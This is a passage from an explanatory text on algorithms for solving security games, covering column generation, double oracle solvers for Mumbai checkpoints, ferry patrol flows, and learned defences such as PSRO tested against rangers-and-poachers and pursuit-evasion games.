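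For this reason, Xu's theorem leaves out network interdiction, in which the defender guards links and the attacker picks a path. Xu places it in a wider class of games that is EXP-hard to solve even when the games are zero-sum. An EXP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time, and provably has no polynomial-time solution method. But this result describes the hardest games in the class, and interdiction games may be easier.

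### Where the hardest instances lie

An agency can't predict from worst-case results how long its own game will take to solve. *The Deployment-to-Saturation Ratio in Security Games* (Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe, 2012) tested several different algorithms on random games and found that they were slowest when this ratio was about one half. The ratio is the number of guards the defender has divided by the number at which adding another would no longer help.

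With very few guards, the defender has few deployments to compare, and with nearly enough guards to cover every target, the defender only has to choose which targets to leave open. With 20 targets, there are 15,504 ways to place either 5 or 15 guards, but 184,756 ways to place 10. The number of deployments can't fully explain the difficulty, however, because some games with far more deployments are easy to solve.

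The finding also affects how to read speed comparisons. If all 20 targets are worth guarding, a test with 20 targets and five guards has a ratio of about a quarter, so an algorithm that runs quickly on it may be slower with ten guards.

### An open problem about attacker types

Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, asks whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a Bayes–Nash equilibrium in simple Bayesian security games with several attacker types. In such an equilibrium, nobody sees anyone else's strategy first, each type of attacker responds as well as he can, and the defender responds as well as she can to the mixture of types. Conitzer first posed this basic question in 2015, and it remains unanswered. The Stackelberg version is NP-hard, but nobody has proved the same for the Bayes–Nash version.

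With a single attacker type, the defender can convert the game to a zero-sum one by rescaling the attack probabilities and dividing them by their total. This conversion fails with several types because each type's probabilities must add up to 1 separately, and dividing each set by its own total changes how much weight that type carries in the defender's decision.

*Catcher-Evader Games* (2016) offers an algorithm for a broader class of games that includes these. The algorithm ran fast in experiments, but the paper leaves open whether it, or any other algorithm, always takes polynomial time. The experiments suggest that a polynomial-time algorithm may exist, though an algorithm can be fast on typical games and still very slow on a few.

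Conitzer also gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. In his blog post *More on AI and math*, he reports that the model found some possible approaches and some solvable special cases, but no general answer. A later update announces a solution to the main version of another open problem in the post, about designing mechanisms for group decisions. The post mentions no solution for security games, and the question appears to be still open in December 2026.

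## How do exact solvers handle defences too numerous to list?

In a large game the defender may have more possible deployments than a computer can store, but her best mixed strategy needs only a few of them. Exact solvers start with a short list of deployments, solve the game using only those, then search for a missing deployment that would improve the result.

### Why a few deployments are enough

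If there are only two targets, each deployment is a point on a chart with one target's coverage on each axis. The defender's mixed strategies fill the shape with deployments at its corners. Any point in that shape lies in a triangle formed by three of the corners, so she can produce any achievable coverage by mixing at most three deployments. The same reasoning with n targets gives the limit of n + 1 deployments mentioned earlier. Xu concludes that every zero-sum security game has an optimal defence within that limit, whatever rules restrict the deployments.

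The argument relies only on coverage, so it also works in games that aren't zero-sum, provided that the struck target's coverage is the only coverage that affects the payoffs. With 100 targets and ten guards, the defender needs at most 101 of the 17 trillion possible deployments. In the four-target game she needs three, because the guard never goes to D.

The result doesn't tell her which deployments to use, so a solver needs some way of finding them.

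### Adding one deployment at a time

Column generation is a standard technique for linear programs with too many unknowns to write down. The name comes from the program's table of coefficients, in which each unknown has its own column. In a zero-sum security game it works like this:

1. Solve the game using only the deployments on the list. This gives a mixed strategy for each player.
2. Solve the defender's best-response problem: weight the targets according to the attacker's current strategy, and find the deployment, on the list or not, that covers the most weight.
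3. If it covers more than the deployments already in use, add it to the list and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

If step 2 finds no deployment that beats the defender's current mix against the attacker's current strategy, then none exists. The attacker could limit her to her current payoff in the full game by keeping that strategy, so no other mix can guarantee her more.

*Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* (Jain, Kardeş and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with five flights and three air marshals. A marshal can cover flights 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, or 5 and 1. No flight may carry more than one marshal, so only two marshals can work at once, and every deployment leaves one flight open. The defender gets 1 if the attacker strikes a covered flight and −5 if he strikes an open one. The attacker's payoffs are the reverse.

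Suppose the list starts with the deployment that leaves flight 5 open. The attacker strikes flight 5, so flight 5 gets all the weight, and the search returns a deployment that covers it, perhaps the one that leaves flight 4 open. The defender now mixes the two deployments equally, the weight splits between flights 4 and 5, and the next search returns a deployment that covers both flights.

| Deployments on the list | Chance that each exposed flight is open | Defender's payoff |
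|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −5 |
| 2 | 1/2 | −2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | −1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 1/5 | −0.2 |

Once all five deployments are on the list, the flights have equal weight and no deployment covers more than four of them, so the method stops. ERASER-C, the earlier program for air marshals, wrongly reports that all five flights can be fully covered. That answer would be right if two marshals could be on the same flight, because three marshals could then cover all five.

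### The ASPEN solver

Jain, Kardeş and colleagues built ASPEN, a solver for schedules of any length and shape. It also handles games that aren't zero-sum, which need a separate linear program for each flight the attacker might strike.

In these programs, covering a flight can change the defender's payoff and also what the attacker prefers to strike. ASPEN therefore gives each flight t a cost with two parts:

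cost_t = w_t (U_d^c(t) − U_d^u(t)) + (y_t − z_t) (U_a^c(t) − U_a^u(t))

The numbers w_t, y_t and z_t are shadow prices, which measure how much the best payoff would change if a constraint were loosened slightly. They belong to the constraints that set the defender's and attacker's payoffs and stop the attacker from preferring flight t to the one being considered. In the paper's sign convention, the best deployment to add has the flights with the lowest total cost.

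ASPEN searches for a deployment by solving a flow problem. The marshals travel from a source to a sink, and each permitted schedule is a separate path between them with one link per flight. Marshals without an assignment take a spare path. Extra constraints allow at most one marshal on each flight, however many schedules include it. With these constraints, every whole-number flow is a legal deployment.

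Ordinary flow problems have fast algorithms, but these extra constraints link separate paths, so the search in each round can still be difficult when schedules contain three or more flights.

There is also one program to solve for each flight. ASPEN skips most of them by first computing an upper limit on what the defender could get from each possible attack. To find these limits, it ignores the schedules and lets the marshals spread their coverage freely, much as ORIGAMI does. It then solves the programs in order, starting with the attack that has the highest limit, and stops when it has an exact solution at least as good as the next limit. Combining this kind of search with column generation is called branch and price.

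In tests with 200 flights and 600 two-flight schedules, ASPEN generated 126 to 327 deployments on average. A standard branch-and-price solver without the ORIGAMI-style limits generated about 1,400 to 2,000 within a 30-minute cap. ASPEN was up to six times faster than ERASER-C on the simple round trips that ERASER-C was designed for. That comparison includes the time to turn ERASER-C's coverage into rosters, a step ASPEN doesn't need.

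The larger tests had 200 flights, 1,000 schedules and up to 20 marshals. Ten marshals allow up to 2.6 × 10^23 deployments. An optimal mix needs at most 201 deployments, and ASPEN generated roughly two to six times that many, between 456 and 1,124. For schedules of five flights, doubling the marshals from 10 to 20 raised the number generated only from 941 to 1,124 and barely changed the run time.

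These are good results for an NP-hard problem, but 200 flights is a small network. US carriers were flying more than 27,000 domestic flights a day when the paper appeared.

### Adding options for both players

Column generation keeps a complete list of the attacker's options. That works when he picks one of 200 flights, but a city has too many routes to list. The double oracle method starts with a short list for each player and extends both. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced it for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent places hidden sensors to watch it.

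An oracle here is a routine that finds one player's best response to the other's mixed strategy. In each round, the method solves the small game formed by the two lists, uses the oracles to find each player's best response in the full game, and adds any new responses to the lists.

In the four-target game, suppose the method starts with the guard at A and an attack on A.

| Round | Guard posts listed | Attacks listed | Attacker's expected payoff | New best response |
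|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0 | Attack B |
| 2 | A | A, B | 6 | Guard B |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | 3.75 | Attack C |
| 4 | A, B | A, B, C | 4 | Guard C |
| 5 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 3.87 | None |

In round 3 the defender guards A 62.5 per cent of the time and B the rest, so the attacker averages 3.75 by striking either. He can get 4 at C, so C joins his list. In round 4 he strikes C every time because no post on the defender's list protects it, and the defender's best response is to guard C. Round 5 gives the equilibrium mix from earlier sections, and D never joins either list.

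The best responses show how close the method is to the answer. The attacker's payoff doesn't, because it goes up when his list grows and down when hers does. In round 3, the attacker's best response to the defender's mix earns him 4, so she never loses more than 4 on average with that mix. His mix earns him at least 3.75 wherever she puts the guard. The value of the full game therefore lies between 3.75 and 4, and a defender who could tolerate an error of 0.25 could stop there.

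When neither oracle can improve on the current strategies, the two limits are equal. Each strategy is then a best response to the other among all options in the full game, so the pair is an exact equilibrium. The method always reaches this point because both players have a finite number of options, so at worst it adds all of them and solves the full game.

McMahan and colleagues warn that in that case the method is slower than solving the game directly. This can happen even in small games. If all four targets were worth 10, the equilibrium would use every post and every attack, so the method would have to add them all. In a large game, the method may be slow to find a short list of good deployments even if one exists, because each round adds whatever works best against the current strategies, and the defender may later stop using it.

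In the robot experiments, the method took between 14 and 47 rounds. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, it finished in 18.3 seconds, while solving the full linear program took 8,713 seconds (about two and a half hours). The computer ran short of memory on the larger programs, which exaggerates the difference. On the smallest map, the method took 1.9 seconds and the full program took 56.8.

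### Checkpoints on Mumbai's roads

After the terrorist attacks of 2008, the Mumbai police began setting up a limited number of inspection checkpoints around the city. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) models the problem as a game on the road network. The attacker starts at one of several points on the coast and chooses a route to one of several targets. The defender chooses which roads get a checkpoint. The attacker gets nothing if his route crosses a checkpoint, and otherwise gets the value of the target.

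An earlier method, RANGER, tracked only the chance of a checkpoint on each road and added up those chances along a route to estimate the risk of capture. This counts a deployment twice if it blocks two roads on the same route.

In one of the paper's examples, three parallel roads lead from the start to target 1, and a single road continues from there to target 2. The targets are worth 1 and 2, and the defender has two checkpoints. RANGER puts a checkpoint on each of the parallel roads 60 per cent of the time and on the last road 20 per cent of the time, and predicts an average loss of 0.4. The paper wrongly gives the true loss as at least 0.8. If the defender treats the three parallel roads alike, an attacker heading for target 2 reaches it with probability 4/15, so the defender's average loss is 0.53. The optimal defence reduces this to 0.44.

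The error grows with the value of target 2. If target 2 were worth 100, the defender would lose at least 16.9 on average with RANGER's defence, but she could keep her loss below 1 by always blocking the last road and one of the other three. On street maps of southern Mumbai, RANGER gave a suboptimal defence in at least 90 per cent of trials. Its average error was 215 to 250, and the average target was worth 500.

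RUGGED, the exact solver in the same paper, uses the double oracle method. Both of its best-response problems are NP-hard, and it solves them as mixed-integer programs. The defender has to choose the few roads that block the most dangerous set of routes. The attacker can't treat his problem as finding a shortest path, because the extra risk of using a road depends on which roads he has already used. A checkpoint there doesn't matter on days when the police would have caught him earlier.

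*Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (Jain, Conitzer and Tambe, 2013) presents a faster successor called SNARES. The table gives run times for both solvers on maps of southern Mumbai with three targets and three starting points.

| Junctions | Checkpoints | RUGGED | SNARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4 | 33 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 129 | 4 | 52 minutes | 21 seconds |
| 252 | 1 | 17 seconds | 4 seconds |
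| 252 | 2 | 10 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 252 | 3 | 34 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 252 | 4 | 9.5 hours | 31 seconds |

The largest of these maps has at least 10^12 possible routes and, with four checkpoints, about 10^10 deployments. No computer could store the full payoff table, so solving the game even in 9.5 hours was an advance. RUGGED spends much of its time on the last small improvements. In one test on an artificial network with 50 junctions, it came within 1 per cent of the highest target value after about 210 rounds but needed 310 to reach the exact optimum.

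SNARES is fast mostly because it solves the hard problems less often. In each round, it first tries a quick method that looks for a better response instead of the best one. For the defender, it picks the road that would block the most expected damage, then the road that would block the most of what remains, and so on. These greedy choices always achieve at least 63 per cent of the greatest possible reduction in expected damage. For the attacker, it uses a modified shortest-path algorithm. SNARES solves the hard problems exactly only when the quick method finds no improvement, so the final answer is still optimal.

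SNARES also starts with better lists of deployments and routes. If there were only one target, the defender's best plan would be to spread her checkpoints evenly over the smallest set of roads that cuts the attacker off from it. SNARES takes its first deployments from that set for the most valuable target, and adds the attacker's shortest routes that avoid those deployments.

On random networks with 50 junctions, RUGGED took 330 seconds on average. The better starting lists cut this to 77 seconds, but random starting deployments raised it to 435. The quick responses alone cut the average from 330 seconds to 4.5. With quick responses for both players, SNARES had to solve the defender's exact problem in under 2 per cent of rounds and the attacker's in about 16 per cent.

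The 2013 paper appears to reuse the Mumbai times from 2011, when RUGGED ran on a computer with only 2 GB of memory. The hardware may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain most of it. On random networks with 150 junctions, RUGGED took 6,021 seconds and SNARES took 6.5 seconds.

SNARES also solved the road network of the whole city, with 9,503 junctions and 20,416 streets.

| Checkpoints | 4 targets | 8 targets |
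|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 5 | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 10 | 27 seconds | 2.2 minutes |
| 15 | 13 seconds | 1.7 minutes |

Solving the game with five checkpoints took far longer than with one or 15, and the random games in the previous section showed the same pattern. Map size is therefore a poor guide to run time. The tests placed starting points and targets arbitrarily, so a real set of targets could be easier or harder to solve. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* cites the Mumbai result but cautions that these algorithms can't always be applied to real problems.

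### Patrols that move through time and space

Sometimes the defender can avoid generating routes. *Protecting Moving Targets with Multiple Mobile Resources* (Fang, Jiang and Tambe, 2013) studies patrol boats that protect passenger ferries from an attacker who might ram a ferry with a boat full of explosives. The ferries follow a timetable along a straight line between two terminals. A patrol boat protects any ferry within a fixed distance of it.

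A boat that can reach any of N positions along the line in one step has N^M possible routes over M points in time. A 30-minute shift with 11 positions and a step every two minutes has 16 points in time, so there are 11^16 possible routes, or about 46 quadrillion.

The flow representation replaces the routes with one unknown for each possible move. Write f(i, j, k) for the probability that the boat goes from position i at time k to position j at time k + 1. In the example, this needs 15 × 11² = 1,815 unknowns. They have to satisfy three conditions:

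- The probabilities of all the moves in each time step add up to 1.
- The probability of arriving at a position equals the probability of leaving it. Both equal p(i, k), the chance that the boat is at position i at time k.
- f(i, j, k) is 0 if the boat isn't fast enough to make the move.

The chance that a boat is protecting a ferry at time k is the sum of p(i, k) over the positions within range of the ferry. If a boat in range stops a fraction C of attacks, the attacker's expected payoff is (1 − C × that chance) × the ferry's value at that time. A linear program chooses the flows that minimise the highest expected payoff available to the attacker.

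Replacing routes with flows doesn't affect the result, because the payoffs depend only on where the boat is at the moment of the attack. In Mumbai, by contrast, whether the police caught an attacker depended on his whole route.

Different mixtures of routes can produce the same flows. Suppose a boat starts at either end with equal probability, passes through the middle, and finishes at either end with equal probability. It could always return to the end it came from, or it could pick an end at random when it reaches the middle. The flows are identical, but in the first case anyone who saw the boat set out would know where it would finish.

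At every step, the defender can choose her next move at random, going from i to j with probability f(i, j, k)/p(i, k). This can produce up to N^M different routes and is hard to predict. If the crews need a fixed set of routes to learn, she can instead split the flows into at most MN² routes. In the model, the attacker fixes his plan in advance and doesn't react to what he sees on the day, so the two methods are equally good.

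The attacker can also strike between the M points in time. In one example, his expected payoff is 1.20 at the start of a time step and 1.00 at the end, but it gets as high as 1.70 in between because for a moment no boat is in range. Fang and colleagues find every moment at which a boat could come into range of a ferry or leave it. Between consecutive moments, the attacker's expected payoff changes linearly, so the program only has to check the ends of each interval.

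Accounting for attacks between the regular time steps made a large difference in a simulation with three ferries and two boats. A program that checked only the regular steps found a defence that seemed to limit the attacker's payoff to 3.50, but he could get 4.99 by striking between steps. The full program limited him to 3.82 no matter when he struck.

A shorter account of the same work, *Optimal Patrol Strategy for Protecting Moving Targets with Multiple Mobile Resources* (Fang, Jiang and Tambe, 2013), contrasts it with an earlier model of moving targets. The earlier model had nonlinear constraints and was already difficult to scale with one patrol.

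The flow program grows quickly as boats are added. Two boats in different places may be protecting the same ferry, so the program has to track their joint movements, and the number of unknowns grows in proportion to M × N^(2W) for W boats. With only five positions (N) and seven points in time (M), there are 175 unknowns for one boat, 4,375 for two, 109,375 for three and about 2.7 million for four, at which point the computer ran out of memory. Fang and colleagues say that New York needed three or four boats, which the program could handle only on a coarse grid.

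*Layered Graph Security Games* (2024) extends this approach to zero-sum games in which each player's strategy is a path through a network arranged in layers, such as successive points in time. An algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time if the payoffs are linear. But if they are binary, as when a single encounter stops the attacker, even finding a best response can be intractable. The paper's algorithm for binary payoffs again adds strategies a few at a time.

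## What can be done when exact solution is out of reach?

The double oracle method needs a routine that finds each player's best response, and in some games no computer can finish that calculation. For example, a ranger may find and follow a poacher's footprints while the poacher watches for hers. Each player's strategy has to cover everything that player might see along the way. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018) counted more than 10^50 possible states in such a game with a 5×5 grid and 25 moves, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information*. On continuous terrain, where the players can walk in any direction, there are infinitely many routes.

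Researchers look for approximate solutions, often by training neural networks to play the game. The resulting defence is hard to evaluate because the simulated attacker may be weaker than a real one.

### Best responses learned by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program plays a simulated game many times, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make moves that led to high rewards more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that chooses each move based on what the player has seen so far.

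The simplest approach is to train both players at once. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) found a serious problem with this in a game of laser tag. On one map, policies that had trained together scored 20.15 points per game between them, but policies from separate training runs, which differed only in their random seeds, scored 5.71. The score fell because each policy had adapted to the particular opponent it trained with.

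Their alternative, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), is the double oracle method with learned best responses. Suppose the ranger and the poacher each have three policies on their lists. One round then works like this:

1. Simulate many games between each ranger policy and each poacher policy, and record the average payoffs in a 3×3 table.
2. Solve the table as a small game, which gives each player a mix of policies.
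3. Hold the poacher's mix fixed and train a new ranger policy against it. Each practice game begins by drawing one of his policies from the mix.
4. Train a new poacher policy against the ranger's mix in the same way.
5. Add both policies to the lists. The table is now 4×4, with seven new pairs to simulate.

Training works in steps 3 and 4 because a fixed opponent is part of the environment, so the learner faces a single-player problem. Step 2 can use any rule for choosing the mix. Using a Nash equilibrium gives the double oracle method, but Lanctot and colleagues warn that the new policies may then do badly in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. They therefore give every policy on the list a minimum chance of being drawn. With a version that trains policies in parallel, the laser-tag score fell only from 18.72 to 15.90 when the players came from separate runs.

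The exact method stops only when neither player has a better response, which proves that its answer is right. PSRO lacks this guarantee because it stops when training fails to find a better response, and one may still exist. In the earlier four-target example, if training had missed the attack on C, PSRO would have given a loss of 3.75 when the attacker could take 4. If training had missed the attack on B in the first round, PSRO would have given a loss of 0 for a guard who never leaves A, when the true loss is 6.

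### Averaging past play

The main alternative to PSRO builds on fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player repeatedly responds to the average of the opponent's past choices. In the four-target game, suppose the first round is a guard at A and an attack on A. The next four rounds go as follows:

| Round | Guard | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | A | B |
| 3 | A | B |
| 4 | B | B |
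| 5 | B | B |

The guard has now spent 60 per cent of the rounds at A and 40 per cent at B. Used as a mixed strategy, with the guard choosing at random in these proportions, this limits the attacker to an average of 4, close to the equilibrium value of 3.87. If the guard always chose B, its latest choice, it would lose 10. In zero-sum games the players' averages converge to an equilibrium even if their current choices keep changing.

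*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) adapts the idea to long games. Its method, neural fictitious self-play, gives each player two networks. One learns a best response to the opponent by reinforcement learning. The other learns to imitate the first network's past choices, so it approximates the player's average strategy. During training, each player follows the best-response network in about 10 per cent of games and the average network in the rest. After training, the player uses only the average network.

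The stored choices have to represent all of training. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent ones, the method diverged. When they kept a representative sample, it came within about 0.06 of equilibrium in Leduc poker, by their measure of exploitability. Leduc poker is played with six cards and an opening stake of one chip.

Lanctot and colleagues compared the two methods on a harder version of the same game. PSRO improved faster at first, but neural fictitious self-play eventually reached a lower exploitability. They suggest this is because neural fictitious self-play can mix at every decision, while PSRO picks a whole policy at the start and sticks to it. PSRO won more against fixed, weaker opponents, but exploitability matters more to a defender who expects the attacker to look for weaknesses.

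### Rangers and poachers who follow footprints

Wang and colleagues applied PSRO to a patrol game on a grid. The ranger starts at her post, and the poacher enters at one of several points with a supply of snares. At each step both players move one cell or stand still, and the poacher can also set a snare. A snare is more likely to catch an animal where there are more animals. The ranger gains points for removing snares and catching the poacher, and loses points when a snare catches an animal. Each player sees only the opponent's footprints in the current cell but remembers all those seen earlier.

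The DeDOL algorithm starts with rules of thumb instead of random networks. The ranger's first policy, "random sweeping", is to walk to the edge of the park and along it until she finds footprints, then follow them. In training, the opponent usually plays his equilibrium mix, but 15 per cent of the time he picks one of his policies uniformly at random. On the smallest grid, this raised the ranger's payoff from 0.60 to 0.73 on one kind of map and from 0.12 to 0.64 on the other. DeDOL can also train separate policies for each entry point before combining them in the full game.

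The table gives the ranger's average payoff. "Clustered" maps, unlike "random" ones, have a few areas rich in animals. DeDOL's scores are for the version that trains first on separate entry points and then on the full game.

| Grid and map | Moves | Random sweeping | Plain PSRO | DeDOL | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 random | 4 | −0.04 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| 3×3 clustered | 4 | −0.09 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
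| 5×5 random | 25 | −1.91 | −8.98 | −0.42 | too large |
| 5×5 clustered | 25 | −1.16 | −9.09 | 0.60 | too large |
| 7×7 random | 75 | −4.06 | −10.65 | −0.54 | too large |
| 7×7 clustered | 75 | −4.25 | −10.08 | −2.35 | too large |

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is a standard method for poker. It repeatedly works through the tree of possible moves and shifts each decision towards whatever would have done better. It beat DeDOL on the 3×3 grid, but it has to store the whole tree, which was impossible for the larger games.

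DeDOL's lead over plain PSRO on the larger grids is less impressive than it looks, because plain PSRO started from random networks and completed only four rounds in three to five days of computing. Random sweeping is a fairer comparison, and DeDOL beat it on every map.

The scores on the 3×3 grid are against the poacher's exact best response. On the larger grids, Wang and colleagues could only train another network to play the poacher, so a better poacher might lower any of those scores. This early result comes from artificial maps and few rounds of training, and it doesn't show how such a policy would do in a real park.

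### Newer methods

Training still takes a lot of computation, and two papers from 2026 try to reduce this for PSRO. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to train with less experience, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove the game simulations. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which covers games with several players in general rather than security games, uses large language models to write policies as code. An agency could read such a policy before using it, but would still need to test it against a strong attacker.

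Other researchers train pursuers in advance so that the pursuers can handle new situations without being retrained from scratch. *Grasper* (Li, Černý and Li, 2024) uses one network to encode the map and starting conditions and another to generate a pursuit policy from that encoding. PSRO can then fine-tune the policy.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) skip the fine-tuning in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*. They train pursuers on graphs made from 76 generated maps, against an evader who plays an exact equilibrium strategy on each one, so the pursuers can't learn to rely on his mistakes. To find this strategy, the algorithm starts from every position in which the pursuers have caught the evader, then works backwards to positions from which they can force a catch in one step, then two, and so on.

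They then tested two pursuers on ten maps that weren't in the training set, including the streets around Times Square and the Eiffel Tower. The pursuers had 128 steps to get next to the evader. Pursuers using the exact solution always succeeded, and the trained ones succeeded in 60 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the map. Pursuers that just took the shortest path towards the evader succeeded in less than 20 per cent of trials on eight of the ten maps. The trained pursuers' results are good, but both sides could see everyone's position throughout, which a real fugitive and the police usually can't.

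### When a different attacker turns up

Testing a learned defence shows only how well it holds up against the attackers tried, so the strength of those attackers matters. *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) shows how much it can matter. In its games, pursuers try to stop an evader from reaching an exit, and a score of 1 means that they always succeed. The games are played on the 200-junction Scotland Yard board and a 151-junction map of Atlanta.

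| Pursuers | Map | Score against shortest-path evader | Score against worst route |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO with pretraining | Scotland Yard | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| PSRO with pretraining | Atlanta | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| NSGZero | Scotland Yard | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| NSGZero | Atlanta | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| New tree search | Scotland Yard | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| New tree search | Atlanta | 0.89 | 0.87 |

NSGZero is an earlier method that combines neural networks with tree search. Its pursuers and the PSRO pursuers had trained against evaders who always took the shortest path to an exit. They were almost unbeatable against those evaders, but an evader who took a different route could defeat them. The problem is the narrow training. PSRO, as Lanctot and colleagues designed it, would avoid this by training new evaders in every round.

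The new method does much of its computation during the game. Beforehand, it exactly solves small games with one or two pursuers and one evader. At each move, it runs up to 2,000 simulations of the next few steps, using the solutions to the small games to choose promising moves and judge the resulting positions. Each decision takes about half a second, though solving the small games for the Scotland Yard map took six and a half hours.

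Even the "worst route" test was too easy for the pursuers, because the evader had to fix his route in advance. On the harder of two 7×7 grids, the new pursuers scored 0.46 against the worst route but only 0.07 against an evader who used tree search himself and could react to them.

Training an attacker to beat one particular defence doesn't solve the problem, since the training may fail. Lu and colleagues trained evaders against their finished pursuers for up to 20,000 games per map. On six of the ten maps, the pursuers did better against these evaders than against the exact equilibrium evader, which isn't designed to exploit their mistakes. Near the Sagrada Família in Barcelona, they caught 76 per cent of the trained evaders and 66 per cent of the equilibrium ones. The equilibrium evader isn't always the toughest opponent either, since the trained evader escaped slightly more often on the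 map of the Bund in Shanghai.

A result that looks stable can have the same weakness. *Energy as a Concealable State* (Mareddy, 2026) models a drone that guards several targets but has to leave them to recharge. When the drone and the attacker simply trained at the same time, the share of attacks the drone stopped fell from 25 to 9 per cent during training. With neural fictitious self-play, the share settled at about 87 per cent in one run, though a second run was noisier.

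With the same battery, a hand-written defence stopped only 25 per cent of attacks by a worst-case attacker. The learned defence may be much better, but a weak learned attacker would also explain the difference. These results are preliminary and don't include a measurement of exploitability, which could settle the question.

### Approximate the defence, but not the attack

Some heuristic methods avoid this problem by approximating only the defender's side. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2019), in *A Generic Metaheuristic Approach to Sequential Security Games*, use an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with a population of random patrol plans and repeatedly changes them:

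- Crossover merges two mixed strategies, halves their probabilities, and usually drops the least likely plans.
- Mutation picks one plan and replaces its moves from some random step onwards.
- Selection favours strategies that give the defender a higher payoff against the attacker's best response.

The algorithm finds that best response by checking every pure strategy the attacker has, so it works only if there are few enough to check. The search may miss the best defence, but it gives the correct payoff for any defence it finds. The defender can also stop it at any time and use the best defence found so far. In tests on 300 games of three kinds, the algorithm found optimal or nearly optimal defences in the vast majority. Other heuristics use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones.

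### Checking a learned defence

In small games, researchers can compute the attacker's exact best response, as Wang and colleagues did on the 3×3 grid. A method that does badly against that response is unlikely to be safe on a larger map. Doing well is weaker evidence of safety, because the larger game may allow attacks that don't exist in the small one.

The small games also have to resemble real ones. *GUARD* builds test games from public data. One uses the GPS tracks of six elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, with ten targets on a 7×7 grid and three ranger bases. Another has 23 pieces of infrastructure in Manhattan's Chinatown, each valued by its type and the number of people nearby.

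Random games, the usual alternative, can make the defender's job look too easy. *GUARD* proves that if every payoff in a general two-player game is a random number between 0 and 1, a leader with n options can expect a payoff of 1 − 1/(n + 1) from her best single option. With 99 options that is 0.99, so she gains little by randomising.

A similar effect appeared in the Chinatown game when guards could cover several targets. The defender's payoff was −0.41 with realistic values, and she mixed 14 strategies. Her payoff was between −0.01 and −0.03 with random values or payoffs, and she used only one or two strategies. But random games aren't always easier, since the double oracle method and similar algorithms converged faster on the realistic games in zero-sum versions.

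The ready-made games last only seven to nine steps, because the number of possible patrol routes grows very quickly with the length of the game. Researchers can use them for exact checks, but not to test how well a learned policy performs over the 75 moves of DeDOL's largest game.

Some approximate methods have a mathematical guarantee, but it may rest on an assumption that is hard to check. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* proves that even approximate solutions are NP-hard to find when the players are averse to risk. It also offers a faster method that improves the defence in small steps, with a limit on how far the result can be from the best. The limit holds only if the search reaches the best point overall, rather than stopping at one that is only better than its neighbours.

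The defender can also bound her worst-case loss. Her loss against any attacker she can simulate is a lower limit. For an upper limit, she can analyse an easier version of the attacker's problem, such as one in which he sees where the guards are. Extra information can't reduce his best payoff, so if she can solve the easier problem exactly, her real loss can't exceed the answer. The upper limit may be far too pessimistic. For the equilibrium mix in the four-target game, assuming he sees each day's roster gives a limit of 7.55, almost twice the true loss of 3.87.

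## What if the defender does not know what the attacker wants?

Every method described so far requires the defender to know the attacker's payoffs. In practice she gets them from experts, who have to judge how a terrorist weighs casualties against publicity, or what a poacher hopes to earn. If she doubts their estimates, she can assign probabilities to different possible payoffs, choose a defence that works across a range of values, or learn the true values by watching where attacks happen.

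### How one wrong payoff moves the attack

In a variant of the four-target game, the defender loses 20 instead of 2 if an attack on D succeeds. D might be a chemical store that matters little to the attacker but whose loss would be a disaster for her. His values are still 10, 6, 4 and 2, so her best defence is the usual mix, which never sends the guard to D. He expects 3.87 from attacking A, B or C and only 2 from attacking D, and she loses 3.87 on average.

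Suppose the experts were wrong and D is worth 4 to the attacker. He attacks D, which is unguarded, and the defender loses 20. If she had known the true value, she could have kept him away by guarding D slightly more than 2 per cent of the time, and her average loss would have been about 3.91. In the original game the same mistake does no harm, because the usual mix limits her average loss to 3.87 whichever target he attacks.

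Optimal defences are sensitive to errors about the attacker's payoffs because they tend to leave several targets equally attractive to the attacker, so a tiny change in one payoff can decide which is attacked. Bulinski and colleagues show that the resulting loss is rarely negligible in random games. If the payoffs of the leader (here the defender) are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and the leader loses no more than Δ when a tie breaks the wrong way is at most proportional to Δ/W.

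### Probabilities for types of attacker

If the defender can put a probability on each type of attacker, she faces the Bayesian game described earlier. In its Stackelberg version, she commits to one mixed strategy against all the types, and each type attacks the target that is best for him. She aims to maximize her average payoff over the types.

Suppose D is worth 2 to one type of attacker and 5 to the other. If the defender ignores D, she loses 3.87 against the first type and 20 against the second. She could instead guard A on four days in seven, B on two and D on one. Both types then expect 30/7, or about 4.29, from A or B, and slightly more coverage at D keeps the second type away from it. She loses 4.29 against either type. This plan is better if the probability of facing the second type is more than about 2.6 per cent.

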